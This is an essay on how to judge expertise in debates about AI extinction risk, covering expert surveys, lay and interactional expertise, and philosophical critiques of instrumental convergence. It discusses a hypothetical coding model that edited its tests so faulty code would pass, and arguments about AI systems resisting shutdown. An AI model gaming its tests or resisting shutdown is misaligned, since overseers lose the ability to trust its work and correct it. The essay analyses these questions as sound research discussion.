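Miller and Pinto describe what a research community shares out as "participation in, and influence over" its discussions. An editor or moderator needs to distinguish three powers within this. A hearing means that others answer a person's criticism, weight means that the person's opinion changes others' estimates, and control means that the person decides who else gets a hearing.

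The threshold for being heard should be low. Miller and Pinto point out that people contribute objections and questions as well as testimony, and that an objection can oblige its target to defend or revise a view. An objection works equally well whoever makes it, so a moderator doesn't need to know who made it. Requiring that each point be relevant and take account of the last reply is enough to keep out cranks.

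How much weight a person's judgment deserves matters only when others defer to it. If readers can check someone's reasons, they can use those reasons to revise their estimates, and the person's standing adds little. But when an expert gives a number without reasons, or reports an experiment that others cannot repeat, readers need evidence that the expert can judge this kind of claim, such as a record of being right or first-hand experience of the work.

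Carlsmith, for example, became somewhat more sceptical of his own view after seeing the superforecasters' numbers. He reasoned that if higher numbers would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him less so. But he did not move far, partly because their written arguments had not persuaded him and partly because their record on long-range questions is less proven. He was judging a challenge to his own work, so a reader might suspect him of being too easy on himself. But he also conceded that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in how they balance considerations, which is hard to set out in writing. If so, the judgment of someone with an excellent record deserves some weight even when their written reasons are unpersuasive.

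Control needs the strictest conditions because whoever holds it can exclude people, and wrongful exclusions are the mistakes a community is least likely to notice. Deep knowledge of one claim does little to prevent them. A specialist in training methods, asked to pick a panel on the whole risk, would choose well on alignment but might only be guessing on incentives. It is safer to divide control among people who know different claims than to require more expertise of one person in charge. Those people should serve limited terms and have to give reasons that a rejected person can appeal against.

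### Expertise without a certificate

Knowing which claim is at stake also makes it easier to recognise experts who have no credential. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) point out that sociologists had shown that people outside the scientific elite often know things scientists need, but had not said how widely to consult beyond that elite. Politicians usually have to choose their experts before the scientists agree, so they cannot wait for an answer.

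Collins and Evans propose counting people as experts if they have experience of the particular subject, whether or not they have certificates. They reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction and speak of "experience-based experts", who belong to small specialist groups rather than the population at large. In their view, a scientist speaking outside his or her specialism has no more authority than any other citizen. By this rule, the physics professor who endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book did so as an ordinary, if well-informed, reader. Citizens still have political rights over what society should do, but those rights don't make them experts on the facts.

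Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while people with interactional expertise can discuss it competently with those who do but cannot do it themselves. Collins acquired the second kind by spending years among physicists searching for gravitational waves. Collins and Evans say a critic who has never painted may be the best judge of a painting, but they suspect that scientists have a stronger claim to judge the work of their field than artists have to judge art. The line between the two kinds of expertise can blur, and Collins and Evans reconsidered the idea in *Expertise revisited II* after other scholars had taken it up.

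For AI risk, interactional expertise is enough for most hearings and is what a good editor or moderator needs. Contributory expertise matters more in deciding how much weight to give someone's view, particularly on experimental claims. Collins and Evans also give a reason to distrust confident judgments from outside a dispute. Scientists involved in one hear the counter-arguments and stay uncertain for longer than colleagues in other specialisms, who hear only summaries.

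Experience tracks ability better than certificates do, so it does better on the first part of the equality test. It does worse on the public route, because no register lists people with experience and somebody still has to recognise them. The regress that Miller and Pinto describe therefore returns in a milder form.

#### The sheep farmers

In the spring of 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there, and expected to lift the ban in about three weeks. Officials ended the last British restrictions in 2012. In *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), Brian Wynne, a sociologist who interviewed the farmers, explained why the forecast was wrong. Government scientists had based it on clay soils, which trap caesium. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills,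 caesium stayed available to plants, and the sheep kept eating it.

The farmers' own knowledge was mostly about sheep and land. When researchers spread a clay mineral on some plots to bind the caesium, and fenced sheep in to compare the results, farmers warned that hill sheep used to roaming would lose condition in pens. According to Wynne, the researchers later dropped the experiment but never acknowledged the criticism. That falls short of Longino's uptake, which requires a reply as well as a change.

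In Collins and Evans's terms, the farmers had contributory expertise on hill sheep, but they and the scientists could not talk easily to each other. The farmers' expertise also did not cover where the caesium came from. Many suspected that some of it came from Sellafield, a nuclear site on the nearby coast that had had a serious fire in 1957. They had good reason to ask, but tracing caesium to its source takes laboratory measurements.

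#### The AIDS activists

American AIDS activists began with less relevant experience and got much further. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, studied how they won a say in AIDS drug trials. In the mid-1980s they campaigned for faster approval of experimental treatments, then turned to the trials themselves, partly because they saw that there were few drugs to approve. Protests at the Food and Drug Administration in 1988 and the National Institutes of Health in 1990, each with more than a thousand people, helped get officials' attention.

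Activists could not explain what was wrong with a trial's entry rules through street protest, so a core group taught themselves the science. Many began with the protocol of one trial and worked back to the virology and statistics behind it. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other activists. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that he would have punished a medical student for giving a lecture like Harrington's first one to the researchers, but said Harrington had since become an important contributor. As the activists learned the language, researchers felt bound by their own norms to consider the activists' arguments on their merits.

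One of their main criticisms concerned "clean" data. Trials often excluded patients who had taken other medicines, because mixed histories make results harder to interpret. Terry Sutton, who hoped a new drug would save his sight, could not join its trial because he had already taken another drug for the same infection. The activists argued that such rules led desperate patients to lie about their medicines, which made the data worse. Their argument drew on a distinction that Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor, had made in 1983 between trials that aim at tidy answers and trials that aim to guide ordinary treatment. John James, a former computer programmer who edited a newsletter on AIDS treatments, took up the distinction and explained it to his readers.

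By the time Epstein wrote, activists were full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development. They had first gained a hearing, then influence, and then a share of control. The NIH also required the activists' committee to represent all the communities affected by HIV. Debates on the ethics of trials had focused on protecting patients from risk, and the activists argued that patients also had a right to accept it. Researchers who wanted uniform groups of patients had to defend that preference.

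Besides knowing the subject, the AIDS activists could summon angry crowds, and researchers needed their goodwill to recruit patients. A forum writer has no such leverage over an AI company, so the case is weak evidence that learning the subject is enough to get a hearing. The activists' knowledge also didn't make them representative of patients. Most of the leaders were white, middle-class, well-educated men, and one woman said later that she had represented activists and never people with AIDS. Their committee seats depended both on knowing about trials and on speaking for patients, and a committee needs different evidence for each.

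### Who trespasses

The activists learned a field's language before they tried to change it. *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, is about experts who skip that step. He calls people trespassers when they are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later promoted large doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer. Trespassers may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both, and they have trouble noticing this because noticing takes the competence they lack.

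Ballantyne thinks trespass is especially likely on questions that need evidence and skills from two or more fields. He considers three defences a trespasser might offer: the other field has no relevant evidence, the trespasser's own evidence settles the question whatever the other field holds, or the trespasser's skills transfer. He thinks these defences are hard to establish, and that most trespassers should be less confident and work with people from the other field. Superforecasters who estimate AI risk rely on the third defence, and Carlsmith's doubt about their long-range record is a doubt about how far their skills transfer.

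The risk of extinction from AI belongs to no field, so nobody can trespass on the question as a whole, but people can trespass on the separate claims within it. A philosopher who makes claims about how neural networks learn trespasses on machine learning, and a machine learning researcher trespasses on ethics by saying that human disempowerment would be no great loss. Cantrill's complaint about Hinton and the radiologists was an accusation of trespass. Nobody has expert knowledge of whether people could correct a far more capable system, so everyone who speaks about that should be unsure, whatever their degree.

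Anyone who gives a single figure for the whole risk has to cross several of these boundaries. Forbidding this would leave policymakers with nobody to combine the separate judgments, and Ballantyne asks only that people who do it be modest. Readers can reasonably expect them to say which parts of the estimate are their own work and which are borrowed. Carlsmith did this for timelines, saying that his views came partly from colleagues' investigations and that he would not spend long on the subject.

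### A software engineer's objection

Suppose an AI company researcher with a doctorate in machine learning posts a result on a forum. Her team trained a model to write software by rewarding it when its code passed automatic tests. Sometimes the model edited the tests so that faulty code would pass. She concludes that training gave the model the goal of getting rewards and that it will pursue this goal elsewhere. A software engineer without a doctorate replies that her conclusion does not follow. He has built automatic tests for ten years, and he notices that the instructions told the model to make the tests pass and that nothing in the setup prohibited editing the test files. The model may simply have followed its instructions.

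Their dispute bears on how hard alignment is, but it includes smaller questions about what the set-up allowed the model to do, whether the behaviour will carry over to unfamiliar settings, and whether behaviour like this amounts to having a goal.

The moderator should make sure the engineer is heard at once, since his objection bears on the evidence and nobody has answered it. The researcher owes him a reply, ideally an experiment. She could lock the test files, or tell the model to leave them alone, and see whether it finds another way to get the reward without doing the work.

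How much weight to give the engineer depends on the question. He is probably a better judge than she is of what the set-up allowed, because he builds such things, and a reader who cannot follow the details could sensibly defer to him on that after looking at tests he has built. His work gives him little insight into whether the behaviour will carry over. People who have trained models and then tried them in unfamiliar settings have the relevant experience. If he has read their work closely and argued with them for a couple of years, he may have interactional expertise, which helps him ask good questions but does not make a bare "I doubt it" worth much. Philosophers have long studied what it means to have a goal, and her doctorate gives her no obvious advantage over him in judging whether the model has one.

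The forum might invite him to review the test set-ups in future posts, which would give him some control over a matter he understands. But one good objection is a poor reason to let him decide which research on goals the forum accepts, and her doctorate would not be enough to let her decide either.

Suppose she runs the experiment and he turns out to be right that the model writes honest code when the files are locked. He then posts that fears of extinction from AI are nonsense. The result removes one piece of evidence for one of the six claims and shows nothing about the others. Other members may answer him, but being right about the tests doesn't make his opinion a reason for anyone to lower their estimate of the risk.

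## What a machine learning degree shows

The researcher whose model edited its tests had a doctorate in machine learning, and the engineer who found the gap in her set-up did not. Comparing their degrees would have settled the dispute wrongly. Even so, a moderator with fifty such disputes and no time to read them would probably do better by comparing degrees than by choosing at random, because a doctorate teaches skills that many of these disputes depend on.

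### What the training teaches

Programmers build a modern AI system by setting up a neural network, a very large collection of numbers, and running a training program that repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the network does better on its examples. They do not write the system's behaviour line by line. Doctoral students spend several years training such networks. They see how much the outcome depends on the data and the reward, and how often a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not want. They are therefore unlikely to believe that a company could simply tell its model to be good, or that a model which prints a threatening sentence must have formed a plan.

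Students also learn to distrust results. If a paper reports that a model lied to its users in 30 per cent of conversations, a trained reader will want to know what instructions the model had, whether the researchers repeated the experiment, who decided which answers were lies, and whether an older and simpler model does the same thing. Most students learn to ask these questions after a supervisor or a referee has asked them about their own work. By the time they graduate, they have had to answer strangers' criticism in writing and have sometimes had to give up a result they liked. Longino's uptake requires this habit of responding to criticism, which people without doctorates can acquire by working in a research team.

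The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described in 2022 how this background affects people's thinking about danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes him on two approaches. Engineers start from existing or past systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor but likely to get worse. Philosophers think about the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. Steinhardt calls the engineers "anchored on current state-of-the-art systems". That anchoring helps people assess an experiment but may make it harder to assess a system that does not exist yet.

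These skills are a good reason to give more weight to a trained researcher's opinion on how hard alignment is, particularly when a reader cannot follow the experiment.

### The cement expert

Many people with machine learning degrees have never worked on AI risk. Yampolskiy's paper *AI Risk Skepticism* puts established AI researchers who dismiss the danger under the heading "Wrong Experts". He says they usually specialize in one branch of AI, such as computer vision or knowledge representation, and compares them to someone who knows everything about cement but is not necessarily an expert on where to put a building's emergency exits.

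Comparing a machine learning expert to a cement expert asked about emergency exits works as an objection to a computer vision specialist who talks about extinction. It works less well against someone who trains large language models for a living, who is closer to the engineer who designed the building. Another weakness is that AI risk has no equivalent of the fire engineers who have tested emergency exits and whom a builder can consult. The comparison therefore gives a reason to doubt the machine learning expert without showing that anyone else is better qualified.

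Yampolskiy seems inconsistent about credentials. He also complains that people without formal training in the area, such as psychologists and web developers, comment freely on AI safety, and he compares them to lawyers and business executives giving opinions on cancer. But hardly anybody has formal training in AI risk, and requiring it would count against Yudkowsky just as much.

His last charge is that AI developers have a conflict of interest. Their careers and stock options depend on the technology, he writes, and tobacco and oil companies showed what to expect from people in that position. Estimates of extinction risk from people who have worked for AI developers complicated this in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, Coxon's colleague who put the risk above 10 per cent, has the job of aligning Anthropic's own systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could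 kill us all?* (2026). In interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated the risk at 10 per cent or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both DeepMind and OpenAI, compared the odds to a coin toss. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports these interviews and adds that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

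Cynics think alarm is good marketing because it makes the product sound powerful, and they may be right. If a salary can explain both reassurance and alarm, an editor learns little from it about which to believe.

People with equally good machine learning degrees disagree sharply about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Bengio has compared the industry's present course to Russian roulette with humanity, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. LeCun thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, Field notes, while Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, puts it at 99 per cent. Hinton called 10 per cent within a decade not unreasonable, but said in the same interview that "Nobody knows how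 to estimate it". The prize they share cannot help anyone choose between the three laureates.

### What Field asked and found

Severin Field surveyed experts to find out why they disagree so much about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 took part. Participants needed at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role or at least one accepted paper. Most of the people he invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from his own fellowship, a Cambridge program that supports AI safety research and funded the study.

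Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. The averages Field gives for the safety researchers are all whole numbers of sevenths, so he probably calculated them from only seven people.

Field first asked how well people knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning courses at Stanford and four from reviews of the literature on AI safety. One of the safety terms was *instrumental convergence*, which Field illustrated with a system's tendency to preserve itself whatever its goal. Another, *scalable oversight*, means methods for checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than the people supervising them. The most specialised term, *coherent extrapolated volition*, is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if wiser and better informed, which he proposed as the goal for an AI.

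| Safety term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or knew a fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share of respondents who "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16 per cent knew a little, and an unknown number of the remaining 63 per cent had heard the name. More than a third of respondents, and perhaps many more, had therefore heard of it.

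Respondents were also unfamiliar with some machine learning terms. Almost all of them knew logistic regression, a standard statistical method, but 43 per cent were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, the principle of choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data. Field chose it as a term that specialists would know. Researchers evidently manage without knowing a good deal of vocabulary, including some from their own subject, and they sometimes know an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, which is roughly the idea behind the term.

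Respondents then rated nine statements. Field had used an AI model to extract common objections from 42 interviews with AI researchers, then rewritten the top nine. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Forty-three per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. It is reasonable to hold both views, so sorting experts into believers and deniers would misrepresent some of them.

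Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The safety researchers averaged 1.57, the academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Field found that answers tended to cluster around two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and could always be turned off, and that the danger was exaggerated. Others saw future AI as an agent that might resist control.

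Researchers who knew the safety terms were on the whole more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent (about four people) thought "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", against 41 per cent of the rest. Knowledge of instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with agreeing that the risks are overstated. That accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers, so most of the difference between worried and unworried researchers has some other source.

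### Did ignorance make them sceptics?

Field concludes that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy write more bluntly in their survey of scepticism that "the lack of urgency simply lies in a lack of education". Their survey sorts objections by the type of mistaken thinking involved, and ignorance is an attractive explanation for anyone who has already decided that the sceptics are mistaken. Field does not start from that position, but he took his classification of objections from Yampolskiy.

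The correlation could equally arise because people who are already worried read about AI risk. People who know a lot about factory farming are more likely to be vegetarians, but some stopped eating meat because of what they read, while others read it because they already disliked the idea of killing animals. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Field's sample also includes people whose job is to know the safety terms and who presumably took that job because they were worried. Even seven such people among 111 respondents could account for part of a correlation as small as −0.23.

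Field also gave each participant in the study one of four short texts, chosen at random, and asked for their opinions again afterwards. Stuart Russell's text summarised the fears about alignment, Bill Joy's warned about powerful technologies in general, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's described a dramatic near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. If people were unworried mainly because they didn't know the arguments, Russell's summary should have changed their opinions. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to claim an effect.

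The experiment was weak. Five minutes of reading is too little to get to know a literature, and only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is some evidence against Field's explanation, and so is his own account of it. He suggests that people resisted the texts because they hold coherent worldviews and may be defensive about them. If their views survive reading the argument, their scepticism probably didn't come from not having read it.

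The literature may also be partly to blame. Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers in 2022 and reported that they preferred material written by and for people in machine learning, which tends to be more technical and less philosophical. Respondents in Field's survey also rated Russell's text the most favourably of the four. A researcher may give up on an essay about paperclips and never come across the better argument in a form they would respect.

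Someone could test these explanations by asking a few hundred new doctoral students for their opinions, recording what they read over the next three years, and asking them again. Field's survey does not test them, but it shows that many qualified machine learning researchers have not studied the main arguments about the risk. Whatever the cause, a researcher who says 1 per cent without having met the case for instrumental convergence is reporting an impression. Readers should give it less weight than the same estimate from someone who has read the case and found a fault in it.

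Field also found that the safety researchers knew a little less than the others about empirical machine learning, and some may have studied only the arguments of people who agree with them. An editor can ask any contributor to state the best argument against their own view and explain what is wrong with it. This is a better test than vocabulary, since a person can memorise eight definitions in an afternoon.

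Requiring people to know the terms before they can take part would also be unfair to critics. A reader of Yudkowsky who thinks instrumental convergence is a confusion has no reason to build a career around it. If a forum's members listen only to people fluent in its language, they will lose many people who rejected its premises early on, and they may take the agreement of those who remain as evidence that they are right.

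### Who gets the invitation

Asking more experts does not remove the difficulty, because an organiser has to decide whom to ask. The best-known series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which has questioned researchers four times since 2016. The latest round ran in December 2024, with results published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues. About 10 per cent replied, and the organisers analysed 1,580 responses after removing people invited by mistake.

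The median respondent put the chance that future AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in 2023. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the organisers asked when every *occupation* could be automated, the date moved to 2098. The difference is hard to explain, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and the organisers admit that they do not fully understand it. Each date therefore reflects the wording of the question as well as the experts' opinion.

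Wording also affects the risk figures. Portfolio mentions another study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main one. Researchers can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and worry more about something else without contradicting themselves. In AI Impacts' survey, 83 per cent were seriously concerned about false information, and 46 per cent about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

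AI Impacts found people to invite through their publications, and the leading AI companies have been publishing less and less at the venues it used. The organisers think staff at those companies are probably under-represented. Someone who had spent three years training the most capable models, but had published nothing because their employer forbade it, was not invited, even though a doctoral student with one paper on image compression was.

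Other rules for whose judgment counts produce very different numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard. They answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers, and their average estimate before the event began was 50.5 per cent, against 16.2 per cent among the researchers. The surveys were two years apart, and the organisers had added a word to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event. That audience would not count as expert, but the gap suggests how much self-selection can affect estimates, and safety researchers have also selected themselves by making the subject their career.

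In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed the attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. An older survey of 44 people, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, also produced high estimates, which a commenter noted were well above those in three earlier anonymous surveys.

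The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes more kinds of expert, among them computer scientists, industry professionals, policy researchers and economists (its own description, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). In spring 2026 the institute asked when an AI system would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an even chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. As with Carlsmith's claims, the superforecasters expected capabilities to arrive sooner than the specialists did. These forecasts don't show how accurate each group has been in the past.

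Two further surveys use the word "expert" broadly, in different ways. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) questioned 272 people, including policy advisers and governance specialists, over three rounds in late 2025. Participants rated risks anonymously, saw how the others had reasoned, and could then revise their answers. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But the organisers counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so this figure is not comparable to an estimate of extinction. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people in October 2026 who had written or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints that had not been peer reviewed. Twenty-two per cent of them thought AGI already existed, according to the Romanian site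 Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

| Survey | Who counted as an expert | How the organisers found them | Respondents | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 (published September 2026) | Authors of 2023 papers at six AI venues | Emailed 19,874 addresses | 1,580 | 10% risk of extinction or similar; machines better at every task by 2042 |
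| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Computer scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists | Recruited them for a three-year panel | Varies by round | Eight-hour software tasks by 2030 |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | People attending a summit on existential security | Asked those attending | 59 | 25% risk of extinction or disempowerment before 2100; AGI by 2033 |
| MIT, late 2025 | AI researchers, technologists, policy and governance specialists | Assembled a panel from 37 countries | 272 | 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030 |
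| Cybernews, October 2026 | Authors of AI papers, preprints included | Online survey | 103 | 66% think AGI exists or will within five years |
| Field, 2025 | People with a year's machine learning work or one paper | Emailed authors, students and contacts | 111 | None; 43% think catastrophic risks overstated |
| *History:* AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at leading AI venues | Invited authors | 2,778 | 5% risk of extinction or similar; machines better at every task by 2047 |

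Older results are now of historical interest because their respondents had in mind systems unlike today's. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that experts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and a one in three chance that it would turn out badly or extremely badly. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave an even chance by 2061. A 2009 panel of AI experts convened by the field's main American association, quoted by Yampolskiy, was sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Since then, AI researchers' opinions have changed much more than their qualifications have.

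Even within a single survey, the people who reply may differ from those who do not. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that AI Impacts' 2023 survey might have leaned towards alarm. The researcher who has led all four rounds replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method was. The organisers had found that most groups responded at similar rates, but they could not compare response rates by opinion on extinction, because they did not know the opinions of people who did not reply.

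Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, estimated in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* how much differences in response rates could matter. About 40 per cent of the 2023 respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as unworried ones, the true share would be only about 20 per cent. The same assumption would reduce the share in the December 2024 survey from 51 per cent to about 26 per cent. Nobody knows the real ratio, but a median of 10 per cent from a tenth of those invited is compatible with a much lower median for everyone invited.

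In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of extinction at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. About three-quarters put it at 1 per cent or more, and most governments would take a 1 per cent chance of such a catastrophe seriously. The commentator Richard Hanania is therefore too gloomy when he concludes from the spread of answers, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field cannot agree on anything. The survey is poor evidence for any particular figure, but it is better evidence that publishing AI researchers do not regard the subject as absurd.

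The two surveys measure different things because they invite different people. AI Impacts measures what people who publish on AI think, including many who have never considered the risk carefully. A survey of safety researchers measures what people think after devoting their careers to the risk, and most people who found the arguments unconvincing would have chosen another career. It is a little like polling priests on the existence of God. They know theology, but their agreement is weaker evidence than you would expect from how many of them agree. An editor who quotes either median should say in the same sentence who was invited, and should be suspicious of a writer who quotes only the median that suits the argument.

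### The equality test

A machine learning degree is a fairly good guide to whether someone can contribute on questions about how systems learn. It is a weak guide for the risk as a whole, as the laureates' disagreement shows, and getting one also depends on being able to afford years of low pay. Surveys usually use publication instead, but company secrecy now keeps some of the most experienced people from publishing in journals.

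Universities publish their entry requirements, and a person without a degree can submit a paper to NeurIPS. Both routes are slow, but an outsider can find out what the standard is and check whether they have met it, which most informal standards in AI risk don't allow.

Surveys and newspapers both fail to give people an equal hearing. A survey counts Hinton's answer the same as a second-year student's, but nobody replies to either of them. Newspapers give laureates like Hinton long interviews and ignore a student with a better argument. A survey organiser could partly correct this by asking respondents for their reasons and publishing the best ones on each side with the numbers.

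People without the degree can criticise experts' work, and sometimes they succeed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of the panellists would later say that AI progress had matched a rapid scenario by 2030. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute's report wrongly presented as the probability of the scenario. A forum user called titotal explained the error, and the institute changed its report to match the question, according to a commenter under *Introducing LEAP*. Titotal could do this without a place on the panel because the institute had published the wording of its questions, as anyone who surveys experts can do.

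## What philosophical training shows

The forecasting institute made a mistake in reasoning, which titotal could see without knowing how to train a neural network. Philosophers claim to be trained to find mistakes of this kind. There is also a historical reason to hear them on AI risk, because a philosopher, Nick Bostrom, wrote much of the original argument that AI is dangerous.

### Questions that experiments do not settle

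Bostrom's paperclip maximiser of 2003 was a thought experiment, and in a 2012 paper he set out two general claims behind it. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about paperclips. The second claim, instrumental convergence, led him to conclude that many intelligent agents would probably try to stay in operation and acquire resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008. Both men reasoned from what goals and intelligence are, without a machine on which to test the idea.

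Experimenters now have AI agents to study, but they still have to decide what it means for one to have a goal. The researcher who concluded that training had given her model the goal of getting rewards could mean either of two things. On one view, a system has a goal if assuming so helps people predict what it will do, as when a chess player says that the computer wants to protect its queen. On another, something inside the system must represent the outcome and cause the behaviour. She can test the first claim by locking the test files and watching what the model does, but to test the second she will also have to look inside the network.

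People can also agree about what would happen and disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe, which is the subject of the last of Carlsmith's six claims. Someone who thinks a future run by contented AI systems could be good will count fewer outcomes as catastrophes than someone who values human control for its own sake.

Decision theorists, many of them philosophers, also study how to act when nobody can justify a probability. Suppose one adviser tells a minister that the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent and another says 33 per cent. The average is about 17 per cent, a figure neither adviser believes. She could instead choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, but then she would have to spend heavily against any disaster that somebody can describe. Decision theorists have worked out what such rules imply and where they give absurd results. They haven't agreed on one, but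 they can at least tell the minister which rule she is following.

### The critics of instrumental convergence

Some of the most careful recent criticism of Bostrom's argument has come from other philosophers, and it concerns a step that is easy to miss. A system that runs a warehouse cannot run it while switched off, so it has some reason to avoid being switched off. It does not follow that the system will resist, because it may have stronger reasons to comply, or that it would succeed if it tried. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that the argument from the usefulness of self-preservation to catastrophe needs strong further premises that nobody has yet made precise or supported, and that the empirical case needs substantially more evidence.

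The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a related conclusion using decision theory. He argued that if agents' desires were chosen at random, those desires would bias the agents towards certain choices without guaranteeing them. A bias might mean that 51 agents in 100 resist being switched off, or that 99 do, and anyone predicting disaster needs to know which is closer.

Thorstad, who criticised the power-seeking theorems, has since turned to the informal arguments. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that the case for AI extinction risk rests on a strong version of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, and that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish a version that strong.

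*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the critics have found a lack of support for the claim that AI agents will converge on seeking power, not evidence against it. These papers therefore don't show that AI is safe. Nobody yet has a satisfactory general way to state the claim formally, let alone a proof. Even a proof would leave other premises to defend, including the premise that a superhuman agent which valued power would be a catastrophic danger to humanity.

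Technical papers have started to answer the philosophers' critiques. *The Veto Variable* (2026), on why an AI might treat human override as a cost, names Gallow's objection and replies that its argument makes no assumption about how goals are distributed. If a goal takes time to achieve, stopping the agent early means that it achieves less of it, whatever the goal. But the paper concedes that knowing an incentive's direction without its size is not enough to make a prediction. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (October 2026), a machine learning paper, accepts that the philosophers' critiques "change the empirical burden" but holds that the safety concern still stands. It uses six kinds of task to test copies of the model OLMo-3 saved during training, and a second model judges how far each answer shows the kind of reasoning Bostrom described. The test covers only what a model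 writes, so it does not show what the model would do.

This is uptake in Longino's sense, since both papers answer the criticism and one concedes part of it. But two papers are a small sample, and they are not evidence that any AI company has changed its plans.

### Whether philosophy makes people reason better

Philosophers advertise that their students do well on reasoning tests, but that could be because philosophy attracts people who already reason well. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) reviewed the research in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* and found that philosophers were on average more logical, reflective and open-minded than other people, but that nobody had shown that studying philosophy was the cause. They had found that students in the first week of an introductory course already scored far above average on a test of reflection.

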